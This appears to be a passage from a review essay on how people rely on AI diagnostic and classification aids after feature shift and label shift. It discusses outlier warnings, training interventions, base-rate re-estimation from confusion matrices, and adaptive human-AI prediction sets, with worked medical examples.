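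In a second experiment, a warning that a case had unusual feature values reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement that marked the inliers instead reduced it by 28%, and showing both messages reduced it by 49%. If these reductions applied to participants in the first experiment, those who saw both messages would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

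The two messages worked better together, even though an endorsement adds no information if a warning marks every outlier. Any case without a warning must then be an inlier, but people may not draw this conclusion, or may simply benefit from the reminder. In a third experiment, the messages also helped when the data included cases just outside the training range, which are harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar.

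This is the best evidence here that a remedy for feature shift improves decisions as well as trust. But it comes from a task in which people adjusted a number, and a diagnosis leaves less room for compromise. A doctor who partly believes a warning can't adjust her diagnosis partway, though she can order another test.

### Flagging animals the model had never seen

The reason for a warning may also matter. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to check a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each 18-second round showed 15 pictures. The five that the model misclassified had yellow borders, which marked low confidence, and the rest had green borders. The misclassified pictures were cats and dogs for half of the participants and, for the other half, squirrels and other small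 mammals, which the instructions said the model could not classify.

Harris and colleagues expected people to trust a model more if it flagged animals it had not been trained on than if it flagged its mistakes on cats and dogs. Participants reported a better understanding of how the first model worked (p = 0.039), but they did not rate its performance or purpose significantly higher and were not more willing to rely on it. One result of this strength among four comparisons is weak evidence. Participants who saw animals other than cats and dogs corrected errors faster but corrected fewer of them.

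Every participant saw flags on all of the errors and nowhere else, so the experiment cannot show whether flags help. Participants lost 25 cents from a $5 bonus for each picture that was wrong at the end, and kept $3.30 on average, which implies about seven wrong pictures out of 75. Accepting every classification would have left 25 wrong. But most people can tell a cat from a dog without a yellow border, so participants might have corrected many of the errors without the flags.

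The squirrels are not a clean example of feature shift either, because they introduce both a new kind of input and a new outcome, "other", which has a base rate of zero in the training data. The same is true of Park and colleagues' faces. Detectors and warnings may look more useful in such tests than they would for an unusual patient who has one of the usual diseases.

A system can also hand a case over to the user instead of warning them. *Learning to defer* methods do this when the person is more likely to be right than the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that these methods struggle when the data shift, and proposes adjusting the handover rule to the model's uncertainty. In the A/B example, handing over group B is the first rule in the opening table, so it would help much more after the feature shift than after the label shift.

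### Teaching people where an AI fails

Warnings have to arrive with each case, whereas training might prepare users for cases that no detector flags. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their use of a model. In principle, users who know that models can fail outside their training data have a reason to be careful with unfamiliar cases. But this knowledge helps little if they don't know what the training data contained, and it gives them no reason to doubt a positive prediction for an ordinary patient after a disease has become rare.

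Practical exercises have had discouraging results. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with an AI's help. They judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, then judged another ten, following the two-step procedure. Three groups used the middle eight as debugging exercises, in which they corrected the AI's explanation, said whether its advice was right, and got feedback on both. The control group judged the same eight reviews normally, without feedback.

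The exercises neither gave people a more accurate idea of the AI's performance nor made their reliance more appropriate, although He and colleagues had expected both. Across the three groups, RAIR fell from 38% to 30%, RSR from 64% to 61%, and accuracy from 67% to 63%. People accepted right advice slightly more often than wrong advice before the exercises (38% against 36%) but less often afterwards (30% against 39%). These averages rest on few cases per person.

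The exercises may not have caused the decline, because He et al. found no significant difference between the changes in the four groups, including the control group. If the exercises did do harm, their design suggests why. The AI judged eight of every ten reviews correctly in the main task, but participants thought it judged only six correctly, so they needed more confidence in it. The exercises then showed them equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, which would have confirmed their low opinion.

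The experiment also did not involve a shift, since every review came from the same dataset. He and colleagues randomly chose whether the AI's advice would be right in each exercise, so participants had little chance to learn what kind of review it tended to misjudge. A lesson about feature shift could at least point to something recognisable, such as a patient's age. A lesson about label shift would have to teach people how differently to treat the AI's positive and negative predictions.

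### Estimating the new base rate without diagnoses

That amount depends on the new base rate. The hospital often can't count diagnoses right away because it has only the AI's predictions. Under label shift, it can estimate the base rate from those predictions because the AI's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

The calculation starts with the AI's confusion matrix, which lists how often it gives each answer for each true outcome. The developers can measure this on old cases with known diagnoses that they did not use for training. In the A/B example, the AI calls 88% of sick patients and 12% of healthy ones positive. If q is the share of new patients it calls positive and π is the unknown base rate, then

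q = 0.88 × π + 0.12 × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12)

After the label shift, the AI calls 19.6% of patients positive, so the estimate is 0.076/0.76, or 10%, which is correct. With several diseases, the hospital has one such equation per answer and solves them together. In matrix form, q = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹q, where each column of C holds the rates of the AI's answers for one disease. This fails if the AI answers in the same way for two diseases, because the hospital then can't tell from its answers which one has become more common.

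The last step is to correct the AI's scores for the new base rate with the formula given earlier.

The estimate needs many patients to be accurate. With 1,000, it would usually fall within about 3 percentage points of the true 10%. With 60, it could easily be off by 13 points, and about 8% of the time the AI would call so few patients positive that the formula would give a negative base rate. The estimate is less accurate with a weaker AI, because the formula divides by the difference between the shares of sick and healthy patients the AI calls positive, and that difference is smaller. If the AI called 60% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones positive, the formula would divide by 0.2 instead of 0.76.

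### Telling users the new figures

When the hospital corrects the scores, it can also tell the doctor what has changed. There is little evidence on whether telling the doctor improves reliance. The mine-detection and dengue experiments gave participants some information of this kind, but neither compared people who knew the new base rate with people who did not, and literature searches found no study that did.

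*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) investigates how a low-quality AI adviser can mislead people who are trying to detect lies if they aren't told its quality. Lu and Yin's second experiment showed that a stated accuracy can change how much people rely on a model. After the label shift in the A/B example, though, the AI's overall accuracy would still be 88%, so stating it might reassure the doctor about positive calls she should no longer trust.

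The base rate is more useful, but she would have to combine it with the AI's sensitivity and specificity, which people often do badly. Giving her the predictive value, such as "Of 100 positive calls, about 45 are now correct," avoids that calculation. Even this figure can mislead her when she disagrees with the AI, because the 45% includes patients she would also have called positive, who are more likely to be sick. If she has not adjusted to the lower base rate, only 17% of the AI's positive calls that she disagrees with are correct.

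If she also knows the base rate and adjusts her own diagnoses perfectly, that figure rises to 36%, because she reports the disease only when the signs are strong and her negative answers therefore include more sick patients. How much weight she should give the AI's advice thus depends on what the hospital has told her about the disease. Researchers studying disclosure should measure its effect on people's first answers as well as on their switching. Otherwise, they may mistake a better first answer for lower reliance.

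### When the remedy does not match the shift

A detector of unusual inputs can miss label shift completely. For example, a detector that flags exactly the patients in group B flags 10% of patients both before and after the disease becomes rare. After the label shift, 81 of the AI's 108 false alarms per 1,000 patients are in group A, which the detector does not flag.

A real detector would not do much better. Because no kind of patient becomes more than 1.8 times as common under this label shift, a detector that flagged 5% of patients before the shift will flag at most 9% after it. If sick patients look more unusual than healthy ones, it will flag fewer patients than before. For example, if it flags 8% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones, the share of patients with a warning falls from 5% to 2.6%, while the AI's positive calls become much less reliable. If the detector also gave endorsements,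 the doctor would see most of the AI's false positives marked as familiar.

The opposite mistake, correcting the scores for a new base rate when the inputs have changed, does even more harm if the clinic has to estimate that base rate from the AI's answers. In the fever example, let the AI call a patient positive if they have a fever. In the training data it calls 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones positive. After either shift, 36% of patients have a fever, so the estimated base rate is

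π = (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 10%

This estimate is correct after the label shift. After the feature shift, the true figure is 35%, and the estimate is wrong because sensitivity has fallen to 77%. A clinic that trusted it would lower the risk it assigns to a patient with a fever from 75% to 25%, and to a patient without one from 12.5% to 1.6%, although neither patient's actual risk had changed. The correction, which was meant to prevent false alarms, would then lead doctors to ignore sick patients.

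Users cannot detect this mistake from the AI's answers alone, but they can detect it by testing a few patients. If the clinic tests 20 patients with fever, about 15 should have the disease after the feature shift and about 5 after the label shift.

When both shifts occur, the hospital can apply the method to each group separately. In the combined condition of the proposed experiment, the AI calls 26% of all patients positive, so the method estimates a base rate of 18% instead of the correct 10%. The AI calls 18% of group A and 34% of group B positive, and using each group's own confusion matrix gives an estimated base rate of 10% for both. But the hospital needs enough old cases from group B to measure the AI's error rates there, and it is likely to lack them.

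Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour in hospitals. For new patient groups, they advise monitoring patients' characteristics and retraining the model on more inclusive data. For changes in disease incidence, they advise monitoring diagnoses and recalibrating the model, with retraining if necessary. For seasonal diseases, a hospital could use different models at different times of year. They also want doctors to report models that consistently overestimate or underestimate risk. This requires less of doctors than working out for themselves how much to rely on the model after a shift.

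### Updating shared predictions as outcomes arrive

All of these remedies require someone to know or guess which shift has happened. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works without this knowledge. The person and the AI together produce a set of possible answers, and the system adjusts its rules each time it learns the correct answer.

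Suppose a doctor proposes influenza and a cold. The AI gives influenza a probability of 60%, pneumonia 30% and a cold 2%. The system applies two thresholds. For example, it might keep a diagnosis the doctor proposed if its probability is at least 5%, and add one she did not propose if its probability is at least 25%. It would then drop the cold, add pneumonia, and return influenza and pneumonia.

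The thresholds serve two targets. Of the cases where the doctor's set contains the right answer, the system should lose it in no more than a share ε. Of the cases where she has missed it, the system should fail to add it in no more than a share δ. If s is 1 minus the AI's probability for the correct answer and b is the highest s at which the system keeps one of the doctor's diagnoses, the update after a case where she included the correct answer is

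new b = old b + η × (1 − ε) if the system dropped it

new b = old b − η × ε if the system kept it

The parameter η sets the step size. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, each loss raises b by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so b stops drifting when the system loses one correct answer in 20. The threshold for adding diagnoses works the same way with δ.

Noorani and colleagues prove that, over many cases, the error rates approach their targets however the data change, including through feature shift, label shift or changes in the doctor's habits. With the values above, the proof guarantees a rate of lost answers within about 1 percentage point of the target after 1,000 relevant cases, but only within 18 points after 60.

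The error target is also an average over all patients. If 10% of patients have a disease and the doctor always includes the right answer, the system could drop the disease for half of those with it, make no other errors, and still meet a 5% target. After a label shift towards a rarer disease, those errors would matter most.

Four experiments each tested a different change. Two used pictures of everyday objects. In one of these, the noise added to the images decreased, and in the other, people went from proposing two answers to proposing three. In the third experiment, GPT-5 helped diagnose simulated patients who arrived in order of age, from young to old. In the fourth, the task was to predict violent crime in communities ordered by the share of residents in one racial group. In the two picture experiments, the updated thresholds kept the error rates close to their targets, while fixed thresholds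 did not. In all four, the joint sets contained the right answer more often than the human sets and were smaller than the AI's own sets at the same coverage.

None of the experiments changed the base rate alone. Ordering patients by age probably changed how common each disease was, but it also changed the patients. No one saw the joint sets and responded to them, so the results do not show whether users would rely on such a system appropriately. The human answers came from earlier recordings of people, from lists of diagnoses in the simulated records, or from the true values with noise added.

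The method also needs the correct answer after every case. Clinics follow up positive results more often than negative ones, so the system would learn mostly from the patients it had flagged, and the guarantee would not cover the others.
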